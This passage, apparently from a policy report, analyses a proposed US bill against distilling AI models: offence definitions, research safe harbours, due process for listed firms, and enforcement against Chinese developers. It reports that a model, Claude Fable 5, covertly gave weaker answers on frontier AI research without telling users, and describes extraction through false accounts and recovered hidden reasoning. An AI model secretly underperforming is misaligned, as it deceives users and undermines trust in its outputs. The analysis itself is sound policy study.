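Relying on providers' terms has two advantages. Companies can update a contract within days when distillers find a new technique, while Congress may need years to amend a statute. A developer can also stay safe by following the terms or asking permission. These are good reasons to let a provider close an account for breach of contract, but much weaker reasons for the government to freeze a company's assets. Sokhansanj makes the related point that if every breach of the terms counts as theft, the concept "has no limiting principle".

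To solve the problem, Congress would have to delete both the condition about terms of service and the word "contractual" from the condition about access controls. Otherwise, a provider could argue that its ban on distillation is a contractual control on access. In June, Representative Huizenga offered the bill's text as an addition to a larger bill. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) moves the public list from the State Department to Commerce but repeats the April definition word for word, including "contractual".

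### Fraud, volume or nationality

Maldonado would define the offence as intentional account fraud combined with a systematic effort to extract a model's capabilities. Requiring both seems right, because an offence based on fraud alone would cover a teenager who lies about their country to use a chatbot, and one based on systematic collection alone would cover the university in Toronto.

The definition of "account fraud" should include using stolen API keys and opening new accounts after a provider has banned a firm by name. It should also cover a developer that knowingly gets a reseller to commit the fraud, since otherwise the developer could blame the reseller and keep the data.

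Maldonado also raises the awkward case of the US Defense Department, whose 2026 AI strategy calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Research that Maldonado cites found that commercial models refuse up to 98 per cent of some kinds of military request, which gives the department a reason to train models that refuse less. Maldonado considers distilling a lawfully procured model completely different from fraudulent extraction and wants Congress to say so. A definition based on fraud would make that distinction without a special exemption for the department.

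A volume threshold would be simpler, but it would not separate the known campaigns from ordinary research. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that Google complained in February about a campaign of just over 100,000 requests, which it blamed on companies and researchers seeking a competitive edge. Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek that month. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* puts the datasets that developers use for fine-tuning at around a million prompts. A threshold of 100,000 would therefore include ordinary open research, and raising it to a million would exclude both campaigns.

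A per-account threshold would be even worse. The campaigns in Anthropic's February report averaged about 670 exchanges per fraudulent account. A university that collected a million answers through one account would have about 1,500 times that many.

Congress could also define the offence by who commits it. The AI Cyber Defense Act, which would have NIST write voluntary standards, comes close to this. Johnson reports that its "entities of concern" are foreign people and organisations headquartered in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or acting under the direction of a company based there. A firm's headquarters are usually easy to identify. But the test would treat a student in Beijing who trains a translation tool the same way it treats Alibaba, and would miss a distiller in any other country unless NIST's director designated it.

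The table applies each definition to six cases. The volume test is a hypothetical limit of one million exchanges in 90 days, whatever their purpose. The nationality test is a hypothetical rule that bars anyone with the ties described in the AI Cyber Defense Act from collecting outputs for training.

| Case | H.R. 8283 | Fraud plus systematic extraction | Volume | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
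| Foreign lab using thousands of false accounts | Covered | Covered | Covered, if investigators can link the accounts | Covered only with ties to the four countries |
| Domestic start-up training on outputs under its own name | Fits the definition if the terms forbid it, but faces no penalty | Not covered | Covered if large | Not covered |
| University publishing a dataset of outputs | Depends on the terms and purpose, with penalties only if foreign | Not covered | Covered if large | Covered only with ties to the four countries, if meant for training |
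| Security researcher who finds and reports a leak of protected reasoning | Should not be covered, but officials could infer a training purpose | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Independent evaluator sending heavy traffic | Should not be covered, but officials could infer a training purpose | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Firm buying users' conversation logs | Probably not covered | Not covered, unless it arranged the fraud | Not covered, because it sends no requests | Covered only with ties to the four countries |

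The fraud test gives the most sensible results because it covers the false accounts but not the four cases in which somebody openly does ordinary research or business.

H.R. 8283 could cover some security research. To show that a safeguard fails, a researcher often has to get past it, which meets the bill's condition about access controls. The researcher may also send hundreds of similar requests about one narrow feature, and the bill lets officials infer a purpose from that pattern, even though the researcher isn't training a model.

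Evaluators have the same problem and a second one. They often test a model heavily in the days after its release, and may run the same questions on a client's model for comparison. If the client uses the results to fix its model's weaknesses, the requests to Claude have arguably helped "improve another AI model". The Center for Data Innovation warns that careless rules against distillation could "inadvertently criminalize standard academic benchmarking". Congress could prevent this by stating that measuring a model is not extraction, even if someone later acts on the results.

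Purchased logs are the hardest case for the fraud test. SenseTime reportedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. H.R. 8283 probably wouldn't cover this either, because its conditions all concern "querying" and the buyer sends no queries. The AI company's contract doesn't bind the buyer. An earlier version of Anthropic's commercial terms barred customers from supporting a third party's attempt to build a competing product, but only the seller had accepted those terms. OpenAI's *Education terms* make the customer the owner of the output, so the seller may be selling its own property.

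Congress could make it an offence to buy transcripts that the buyer knows came from fraudulent accounts. The offence should require actual knowledge, because a "had reason to know" standard might cover any buyer who has read the news. Some firms would still train on logs sold by honest users. Banning that too would give providers the property right in outputs that Sokhansanj warns against. The more pressing problem with these sales is probably the privacy of the people in the conversations.

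A good definition would cover anyone who knowingly uses false identities, stolen credentials or new accounts opened after being banned by name to systematically collect a closed model's outputs for training or improving another model. It would also cover anyone who directs someone else to do this. The volume of outputs collected would be evidence that the collection was systematic, but there would be no fixed threshold. Congress could limit sanctions to foreign firms without changing the definition of the offence.

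This definition would not cover a Chinese company that openly used a subsidiary in Singapore and gave its real name. The provider could ban that company, and the definition would apply if it came back under a false name.

### What research stands to lose

Academics and open-model builders use commercial models' outputs at several stages of training. In Interconnects, Lambert lists sample answers to instructions, judgements about which of two answers is better, and checks on a student model's work during reinforcement learning. Both groups also use strong models to transfer particular skills, such as mathematics or coding, to weaker ones. Lambert thinks most start-ups and research groups with fewer resources than xAI have very likely distilled Claude, GPT or Gemini in some way.

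It is often unclear where distillation ends. Lambert describes a developer who uses a GPT model to write training data for a small tool, such as olmOCR, that turns PDFs into clean text. The developer runs the tool on a large collection of documents and trains a new model on the resulting text. Lambert asks whether this final model is distilled from GPT. H.R. 8283 does not limit the number of steps between the original model and the final one, so a cautious university lawyer might say yes. A statute should apply only to a model that someone trains or improves directly with the original model's outputs.

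Providers have so far done little to stop any of this, and open-model builders have largely stopped worrying about the terms of service. As of May 2026, Lambert knew of only one prominent case of a provider restricting corporate accounts, apart from the recent Chinese ones. This record is reassuring about how providers have behaved under their own contracts, but it is weaker evidence of how a university would react to a federal statute. A foreign laboratory that appeared on a public list of attackers could lose its American partnerships, whereas losing an account is a nuisance.

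However, getting access may have become harder. Anthropic's tighter checks on education, security-research and start-up accounts are a reasonable response to fraud, but they also affect the people a research exemption is meant to protect. Anthropic has not published how long honest applicants wait or how many of them it rejects.

The best evidence of providers hindering researchers comes from a different kind of restriction. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes how Anthropic covertly limited the model's usefulness for AI research when it released Fable in June 2026. Fable openly switched users to a weaker model for risky questions about biology or cybersecurity, but it answered requests about developing frontier language models less effectively without telling users.

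Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, Goldman reports, and argued that it "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". The effect would be concentrated on a small group of people. If AI researchers sent 0.3 per cent of all requests and every affected request was theirs, the limits would have weakened one in ten of their answers.

Open-source researchers and many AI safety experts objected, and Anthropic ended the secrecy within days. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes the company's apology to Wired, in which it admitted making "the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic made the limits visible but kept them in place, although Willison would have preferred that it remove them. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert praised the quick change but wrote that it did not fully repair the broken trust.

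This incident shows that a provider can hinder legitimate research without closing any accounts, and that researchers may learn of it only if the provider discloses it. It was not an enforcement action against distillation, however, and it doesn't show that anyone abandoned a project. Nobody appears to have measured how many projects researchers have dropped for fear of the terms.

Losing commercial models as teachers might hurt open research less than expected. Lambert says that OpenThoughts and Olmo, two leading open projects, have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works best. Researchers could therefore rely more on open-weight teachers, which H.R. 8283's definition does not cover.

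But many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese firms that the US government might sanction. Lambert expects it would take more than six months to build replacements that researchers widely adopt, and thinks many researchers would move to closed platforms or other subjects in the meantime. Open research would suffer most from a broad ban on using American models' outputs combined with sanctions that made Chinese open-weight models legally risky. Congress should consider the ban and the sanctions together, even if they are in separate bills.

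### Drafting a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a clause that shields specified conduct, such as good-faith research, from liability. Maldonado wants explicit safe harbours for open-source development, academic research and legitimate security testing, because political pressure can extend a law beyond its original targets.

If Congress adopted the fraud test, most researchers would not need a safe harbour because they use their own names. The safe harbour would mainly protect people with a good reason to conceal their identity or get past a safeguard. For example, an evaluator may want accounts that look ordinary so that the provider can't give the evaluator special treatment.

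The obvious starting point for protecting research is the researcher's purpose. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, describes a bill that would protect AI developers who cooperate in good faith and exclusively to address a covered security risk. A similar clause could protect people who query a model in good faith and exclusively for research, evaluation or security testing.

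A distiller could easily claim a research purpose, since commercial developers publish research papers too. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI's February memo also accused Chinese university laboratories of using its models in ways that could help create competitors. A safe harbour for anyone with a university post would have protected the Chinese researchers who used Claude to build a social-media monitoring tool. Purpose and academic status therefore can't be enough on their own to qualify for protection.

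Identity is harder to fake, so a researcher who wanted to use concealed accounts could first register the project with a neutral government body such as CAISI, which would keep the researcher's name from the provider unless a dispute arose. A distiller might pay a real academic to register on its behalf. To discourage this, the law could require the researcher's university to confirm the project, and bar the university from registering other projects if it knowingly vouched for a false one. Independent researchers have no institution to vouch for them, so they could register with a lower limit on requests.

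A distiller could evade a per-project limit by splitting its collection among front laboratories. If each registered project could collect a million exchanges, enough for a typical fine-tuning set, a distiller with twenty such laboratories could collect 20 million, more than all the campaigns in Anthropic's February report combined. The body should therefore apply a single limit to projects that share a funder or send their data to the same recipient. Larger projects could ask for individual approval.

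The safe harbour should also bar researchers from passing the data privately to a commercial developer, because a distiller could otherwise fund a university project and collect the results. A distiller could still download any dataset the university published, but banning publication would destroy much of the value of the research. A million published answers would also be less than 1 per cent of the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba over three months. A fair compromise would let researchers publish ordinary answers but not any hidden reasoning they recovered.

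Security research needs its own conditions for legal protection. In August 2026, researchers found a flaw in the protection of hidden reasoning, and their report led to a fix. The law should protect a researcher who takes only enough text to demonstrate such a flaw, reports it promptly and then deletes the text.

A distiller might extract reasoning for months and file a report only when the provider noticed. A deadline of fourteen days from discovery would help, but by Anthropic's count DeepSeek generated 12.1 million exchanges in fourteen days in July. The clause also needs a limit on samples, perhaps a few hundred unless the researcher can explain why more were necessary. It should not protect a report that arrives after the provider has asked about the traffic.

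Researchers also need to be able to report to someone other than the provider, because a provider might prefer to ban the researcher and say nothing. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* would have NIST run a programme for voluntary reports of AI flaws. A report to NIST would create a dated record, which would help honest researchers and expose people who claim to have been doing research only after they are caught.

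Finally, the researcher should keep the prompts and a record of how the project used the answers. In a dispute, a neutral reviewer could compare these with the provider's logs. A distiller could invent a record of research, but would struggle to make it match millions of requests in logs it doesn't control. The reviewer should not share the researcher's unpublished work with the provider, which may be a competitor.

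Schiff's bill would create an affirmative defence, meaning that the accused has to prove that the protection applies. OpenAI and Google have large legal departments that can handle this, but a doctoral student might abandon a project rather than risk having to prove anything. Registered projects that meet the conditions should fall outside the offence, so that the government has to prove that a project broke the conditions. Unregistered researchers could still use an affirmative defence.

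The safe harbour could block public penalties and claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act while leaving the provider free to close a researcher's account, ideally with reasons and a human review. A wrongful closure does much less harm than a wrongful sanction, and a right to continued access would let a fake researcher keep extracting during the review. If Congress later found that providers were shutting out critics, it could add a right of access for registered evaluators that would override the companies' terms.

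### Due process for firms on a public list

H.R. 8283 would create a public list without requiring notice, a hearing or a standard of proof, and the list could stay online for up to five years. It would cover attacks from the past year, but the bill's text is unclear on whether a firm that stopped its attacks would be removed sooner. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, so the list could also name an engineer who was following a manager's instructions.

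Just Security prefers the list to sanctions based on secret files, and adds that the bill's regular reports would apply one method to every case. But a consistent method would do little to help a firm that officials have confused with another customer of the same reseller.

Maldonado also calls for a public summary of the evidence, and warns that opaque listings could harm innocent organisations and invite legal challenges abroad. The summary should give the dates, the models involved, the approximate number of requests and the type of evidence linking the requests to the firm. It should also state whether anyone outside the provider has checked the logs.

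The firm should see a draft first and have perhaps thirty days to respond. DeepSeek's staff, for example, could have quickly pointed out the impossible dates in the September advisory.

A guilty firm that receives advance notice could move money or delete records, so there is good reason to freeze assets without warning in an urgent case. That risk does little to justify publishing a firm's name without warning, because these firms already know that the providers suspect them.

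American courts sometimes protect Chinese companies from careless government listings. In January 2021 the Defense Department named Xiaomi, which Anthropic has since accused of distillation, as a company tied to China's military, relying partly on a state award to Xiaomi's founder. That March a federal judge in Washington suspended the designation because the evidence was too weak, and the department dropped it in May. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that a Chinese-owned company was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence before losing its American wind farms.

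Ralls, however, had property in the United States. A developer with no American presence has a much weaker constitutional claim, so Congress should write the rights to notice, reply and court review into the statute. Someone other than the provider should also decide whether the evidence is good enough. Before listing a firm publicly, officials should have to examine the raw logs and at least one source that does not come from a competitor, and show that the firm more likely than not carried out the campaign.

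The statute should also let firms get off the list. A firm could apply for removal at any time by showing that officials had made a mistake, and officials would have to answer within a fixed period, say 90 days. A firm that had carried out a campaign could come off the list after a year without another campaign. This would be fairer than a fixed five-year listing and would give a listed firm a reason to stop.

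## Enforcing a rule against firms in other countries

A well-drafted rule achieves little if nobody can enforce it against a developer in Beijing. Moonshot is a good test case because Anthropic, OpenAI and the White House have all accused it of distillation. Anthropic could sue it, prosecutors could charge it, or the government could sanction it, but each option faces obstacles.

### Suing Moonshot in an American court

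Anthropic would first have to show that an American court has power over Moonshot. If Moonshot's staff accepted a contract with a clause naming an American court, that clause should bind the company. Otherwise, a federal court can hear a claim under a federal law such as the CFAA against a foreign firm that aimed its conduct at the United States. Millions of requests to an American company's model should be enough, if Anthropic can show that Moonshot sent them or told a reseller to send them.

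Anthropic would then have to deliver the lawsuit formally, a step called service. It probably couldn't do this by email. In December 2025, in *Smart Study*, the Second Circuit held that the Hague Service Convention forbids serving defendants in China by email. The plaintiff, Smart Study, lost its claims against the two remaining defendants because it had served them that way (The Fashion Law's *A U.S. Court Just Made It Harder to Sue China-Based Counterfeiters*). TLB's *Second Circuit Holds Hague Service Convention Prohibits Email Service on Chinese Defendants* describes the ruling as the first published appellate decision on the question. It doesn't bind courts in California, but a federal court in Washington State, in the same circuit, followed it in 2026 (Kilpatrick's *Recent Decisions Clarifying Restrictions For Service of Process Under the Hague Convention*).

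The official route, sending translated papers to China's Ministry of Justice, often takes many months. The ministry can refuse a request it thinks infringes China's sovereignty or security. If it doesn't answer, the Convention allows an American judge to enter a default judgment after six months.

Providers could avoid some of this through their terms. In *Rockefeller v. SinoType* (2020), a Chinese company had agreed by contract to accept legal papers by courier, and the California Supreme Court held that the Convention did not apply. But a developer that used a reseller can argue that it never agreed to the provider's terms.

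Most of the evidence about Moonshot's training is presumably in China, whose Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored there to a foreign court without official permission. An American judge can still order Moonshot to produce the evidence and, if the company refuses, let the jury assume that the evidence would have hurt its case. Moonshot might therefore lose the case by refusing, but Anthropic would still have to collect the damages.

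A creditor can enforce an American judgment against property in the United States, including money that American customers owe Moonshot. China has no treaty with the United States on enforcing judgments, so enforcement there depends on Chinese law and reciprocity (Harris Sliwoski's *Enforcing U.S. Judgments in China*). Chinese courts have enforced a few American money judgments since 2017. China Justice Observer's *December 2025 Update* (2025) reports only 120 cases on recognizing judgments between China and 26 foreign countries and regions by the end of 2025, excluding divorces.

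The most useful remedies are the hardest to enforce. According to Chambers' *Enforcement of Judgments 2025* (2025), Chinese courts can enforce foreign damages awards but not foreign injunctions, so Anthropic couldn't use an American order to make Moonshot stop using a distilled model in China. The Chinese Supreme People's Court's 2021 guidance on recognising foreign judgments excludes intellectual-property and unfair-competition cases, and this exclusion probably covers trade secrets. A contract judgment has a better chance of being enforced, but contract damages for distillation would probably be small.

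Arbitration helps a little. Both countries belong to the New York Convention, which requires their courts to enforce most foreign arbitration awards, and OpenAI already sends most disputes with users to arbitration. But an arbitrator has no authority over a firm that never agreed to arbitrate.

American courts have much more power over a Chinese firm if it does business in the United States. In 2024 a judge in Chicago ordered the radio maker Hytera, which had stolen trade secrets from Motorola, to stop selling two-way radios anywhere in the world and to pay $1 million a day until it dropped a related lawsuit in China. Hytera soon dropped the case. Moonshot would have less reason to obey a similar order unless it wanted to keep selling to Americans.

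### Prosecuting people who stay in China

China has no extradition treaty with the United States. Prosecutors could charge Moonshot or its engineers, but American courts generally can't try an individual who never appears, and a company with no presence in the United States can ignore the charges. Just Security therefore recommends starting with sanctions.

Charges would still make travel risky for the accused. Belgium arrested Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, in 2018 and extradited him to the United States, where a judge later sentenced him to 20 years in prison for trying to steal aviation secrets. But allies that make such arrests can face retaliation. After Canada detained Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at Washington's request in 2018, China held two Canadians for almost three years. A government might accept that risk in an espionage case but not in a case about training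 a model on Claude's answers.

### What sanctions could take away

Just Security proposes three phases of escalating restrictions. The government would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. In the second phase, the President would bar American cloud companies from renting these developers computing power for training, and freeze the assets of responsible executives and reseller operators. If the distillation campaigns continued, he would freeze the developers' own assets. At each phase, the government would state what a firm had to do to have the restrictions lifted.

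How much this hurts a firm depends on what it still gets from the United States and its allies. The table gives a rough judgment for the seven firms in Anthropic's September report.

| Firm | Main exposure | Added cost of an Entity List designation | Further cost of frozen assets and a ban on dealings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | New York share listing, overseas cloud and retail businesses | Chips and American technology for its cloud business | American investors, payments and trading partners |
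| Moonshot | Overseas computing and foreign customers | Chips it could otherwise buy legally | Foreign payments and some investors |
| DeepSeek | Nvidia chips | Chips it could otherwise buy legally | Probably modest, since it has few known American ties |
| MiniMax | Foreign users, who bring in most of its revenue | Chips it could otherwise buy legally | App stores and card payments, so possibly most of its revenue |
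| Zhipu | Rented chips, Hong Kong share listing | None, because it is already listed | International investors and customers |
| Xiaomi | American phone chips and Google's Android services | Much of its phone business outside China | Most of its remaining Western business |
| SenseTime | Hong Kong share listing | None, because it is already listed | Modest, since Americans already may not buy its shares |

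A listing would not hurt these firms in proportion to what they are accused of. Xiaomi could lose the most, but Anthropic attributes relatively few exchanges to it. Anthropic attributes about thirty times as many to DeepSeek, which has much less to lose. Officials would therefore have to choose a penalty for each firm, because the same one could ruin Xiaomi's phone business and barely affect DeepSeek.

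A listing would still cut off one legal source of chips. In January 2026 the administration began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 and a comparable AMD chip to Chinese commercial buyers case by case. Just Security says a listing could restore the presumption of denial for the listed firm. This matters less to a firm that can get better chips illegally. IAPS cites reports that DeepSeek trained its V4 model in China on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American export rules bar from China.

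Diplomacy seems to be a bigger obstacle than the legal standard. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List by June 2026, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

### Why a distiller needs chips

IAPS argues that advanced chips help a firm both extract more answers from a provider's model and use the answers it collects. The second claim is stronger, because the provider's machines generate the answers, so extraction itself takes the firm few chips.

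Training on the answers also takes fairly little computing power. It requires about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters the student uses for each token and D is the number of tokens. Suppose the student uses 50 billion parameters per token and trains on a trillion tokens of extracted text. Training then takes 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹² = 3 × 10²³ operations. A thousand chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would finish in about nine days.

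However, the student has to be a capable model to begin with. Training it on 30 trillion tokens of ordinary text would take the same thousand chips about 260 days. Reinforcement learning also requires chips, because the student has to generate its own attempts even if Claude grades them, and the firm needs chips to serve its customers. A shortage of chips therefore wouldn't stop Moonshot from training on Claude's answers, but it would limit how good a model Moonshot could build with them.

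The new American rule on data centres targets this larger need. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned customers. Renting computing in those countries has been one of the main ways Chinese developers use chips they can't import.

### Whether earlier listings changed behaviour

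Two of the firms Anthropic accuses were on the Entity List long before the alleged conduct. The Commerce Department listed SenseTime in October 2019 over surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, and Zhipu in January 2025 over military work. If Anthropic is right, neither listing stopped the firm from using Claude's outputs.

Zhipu has also kept improving its models despite the listing. In a November report, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security and China committees write that the government's standards institute, NIST, rated a Zhipu model the most capable open-weight model yet for cyberattacks (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). On 23 November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The Business Times reports that the delayed GLM-5.5 is meant to have about 3 trillion.

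But two firms are a small sample, and nobody knows how they would have done without being listed. Neither listing concerned distillation. Firms can also evade listings easily. Kharon, a risk-intelligence company cited by Just Security, found that listed Chinese technology firms had set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks.

A harsher measure worked on ZTE, a maker of phones and network equipment. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE because it had broken a settlement over illegal exports. ZTE halted its main operations within weeks, then agreed to pay a $1 billion fine, replace its board and accept outside monitors. It depended on American components for its main products and had a clear way to regain access to them. Unlike DeepSeek, Xiaomi is in a roughly similar position.

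Sanctions can also punish a firm before a court has tested the evidence. The Commerce Department put the Chinese chipmaker Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List in October 2018, and prosecutors charged it with stealing trade secrets from the American company Micron. The listing crippled Jinhua's plans to make memory chips. In February 2024 an American judge acquitted the company because the prosecutors had not proved their case.

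### How China has answered

In July, China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations and the threat of sanctions "AI hegemonism" in *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Announcement*. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but also defended distillation as widespread in both countries.

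The ministry's main factual argument was that Chinese models are released very close in time to American ones. This is some evidence against the claim that Fable was Kimi K3's main teacher, because Anthropic released Fable only weeks before K3 came out, but it is little evidence against the charge that Moonshot was using older Claude models.

In September the ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry also said it was willing to discuss AI with the United States, and that the two presidents had agreed on a formal dialogue.

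Beijing has acted on similar threats. In June it stopped Chinese companies from exporting goods with military uses to ten American firms, after the United States expanded its list of Chinese military companies (Michigan Public, *China hits back at U.S. sanctions*, 2026). In August it imposed sanctions after the United States banned imports of Chinese drones and added 43 Chinese companies to a forced-labour list (Fortune, 2026). Putting three AI developers on the Entity List would probably bring a response of about this size. Freezing Alibaba's assets could bring a much larger one, such as cutting off rare earths. The United States has no meaningful capacity to separate heavy rare earths, according to research cited by Just Security.

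A 2021 Chinese law forbids organisations to help carry out foreign sanctions that Beijing considers discriminatory, and lets Chinese firms sue organisations that harm them by doing so. A cloud company in Singapore with customers in both China and the sanctioning country might be unable to comply with both governments' rules.

### Models that Americans have already downloaded

Sanctions also can't recall a published model. The House chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress had to spend $5 billion to replace, and argue that models will be harder to remove. Somebody can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it in another product without saying where it came from.

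American companies already depend on such models. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen to run an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one of Moonshot's, which became public only after an independent developer identified it. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models.

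DoorDash told the investigators that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families, each costing at least $5,000 in computing and other running expenses. It could replace most of them almost immediately, but one, embedded in a larger system, might take six months. Since only some replacements would be slow, the comparison with Huawei's equipment is a little alarmist.

Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. If the US government stopped them from using Qwen, the two companies would bear the cost of switching, and Alibaba would lose no fees from them. This may change, since the House chairmen say some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

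The President may not be able to use ordinary sanctions to stop downloads of published model weights. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the usual legal basis for sanctions, doesn't let him restrict trade in "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied on that exception to block restrictions on TikTok. A court might treat published weights the same way, though none appears to have ruled on the question.

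Government purchasing rules avoid that problem. The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The Senate's proposed defence bill would go further for the Pentagon. Zhou explains that it would also exclude "derivative models", including those distilled from a restricted model. That could keep the Pentagon from using some leading American alternatives, such as Nvidia's Nemotron models.

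### Whether extraction is illegal elsewhere

American providers could also sue under foreign law, which might be worthwhile in countries where an accused firm has assets or customers. No foreign court appears to have decided a case about distilling a language model through its API, so how the law would apply has to be inferred from general statutes.

A contract claim may be safer in the European Union than in the United States, where copyright law might pre-empt it. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's highest court let a website's terms restrict the use of data that the EU's database law did not protect.

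The EU's database right is a poor fit for distillation. It protects investment in collecting existing data, not in creating new data, and generally belongs only to European makers. An American company whose model writes each answer on request meets neither condition.

European trade-secret law allows people to study a product that is available to the public, or one that they lawfully possess, unless they have a valid duty not to study it. A distiller would say that Claude is available to the public because anyone can buy access. Anthropic would answer that it sells access only under a contract that forbids distillation. As in the United States, hidden reasoning is easier to defend as a trade secret than ordinary answers are.

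British copyright law could help providers because, unusually, it protects some works with no human author and treats whoever made the necessary arrangements as the author. That could be the provider or the customer who wrote the prompt, and OpenAI assigns its rights to customers in any case. The British government has consulted on repealing the rule, so a provider would need to check that it is still in force. Britain's Computer Misuse Act, which forbids unauthorised access, is better suited to cases involving stolen keys.

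Japanese law protects certain commercial data that a business shares only with selected customers, and forbids obtaining it by fraud. But the law covers data that the business has accumulated, and Claude generates each answer only when somebody asks for it. Japanese copyright law also broadly permits copying for data analysis, so a copyright claim over training would be weak even if somebody owned the answers.

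China's own law may be the most useful on paper. Since October 2025, its Anti-Unfair Competition Law has forbidden businesses to obtain or use, by fraud or by evading technical controls, data that another business lawfully holds, if this harms the other business and disrupts competition. Using false accounts and recovering hidden reasoning look very much like what the law forbids. This kind of access could therefore be unlawful even if the Commerce Ministry is right that distillation is lawful in general.

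Chinese courts have also protected a model from copying. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a ruling for Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, against the company behind a camera app called B612. Douyin had trained a model that turns people into cartoon characters, and the court found that the rival had copied the model's structure and parameters. By contrast, a student model trained on Claude's answers has its own parameters, so Anthropic would have to base a claim against Moonshot on how it got the answers.

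A Chinese court could order Moonshot to stop and enforce the order. But Anthropic refuses to serve China, so it might struggle to show harm to competition there. It would also have to supply most of the evidence, because Chinese courts give plaintiffs little power to demand a defendant's records. And a judge would have to rule against a national champion that the government had publicly defended. Still, a suit would cost little compared with a round of sanctions, and if the court refused to apply the statute, the refusal would weaken the government's claim to be defending ordinary competition.

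### Going after resellers, clouds and payment firms

Resellers, cloud companies and payment firms are often easier to reach than developers. Many have offices, servers or bank accounts in countries that cooperate with the United States. A case against a reseller also doesn't require proof that anyone trained a model, since false accounts and stolen keys are enough.

In November, for example, the United States added seven companies to its export blacklist, including Megaspeed entities and an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). American and Singaporean officials had inspected Megaspeed together and interviewed its chief executive. According to Bot Mutiny, American officials will now presume against granting export licences to any of the seven.

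The government acted slowly, though. Investigators opened the case in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, about seventeen months before the listing. Model providers have likewise acted against distillers long before the government did. A reseller could close and reopen under another name many times in the time this case took.

Payment firms could act faster. Chinese customers probably pay resellers through Alipay or WeChat Pay, over which the US government has little influence. But resellers must still pay American providers for their accounts, and they usually need cards that Western networks process. A card network could notice that one source of cards was paying for accounts at several AI companies, a pattern no single provider can see. This wouldn't catch every reseller, and it would do little about stolen API keys, because their use is billed to the victim.

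American cloud companies are the simplest target because Congress can regulate them directly. Foreign ones are harder to regulate, so in the last phase of Just Security's proposal, the United States would threaten to sanction those that keep serving a designated developer. That might work on a company that needs dollars or Nvidia chips, but it would also anger the governments whose help Washington needs.

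Those governments have at least had a warning. Just Security writes that on 24 April 2026 the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to raise alleged extraction by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax with their foreign counterparts. In November The Business Times reported that Malaysia would put its data centres on alert about the companies on the American blacklist.

Serious cooperation would require countries to agree on a definition of the offence, because they usually extradite people only for conduct that is a crime in both. Fraud and the use of stolen credentials are crimes in most countries, but breaking Anthropic's terms of service generally isn't. A law based on false identities would therefore be much easier to enforce abroad than one based on the current definition in H.R. 8283.

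Allies would also need evidence they could use in their own courts. Officials in Singapore, for example, can't search a reseller's office based on an advisory with incorrect dates. American agencies would have to share logs that link particular accounts to the reseller, and providers would have to permit that sharing.

Finally, investigators need to preserve a reseller's records before the reseller deletes them. Formal requests between governments often take months, but the Alibaba campaign described in Anthropic's June letter lasted about six weeks. The United States has agreements with Britain and Australia that let investigators request data directly from companies in the other country. It appears to have no such agreement with Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand, where much of the rented computing is.
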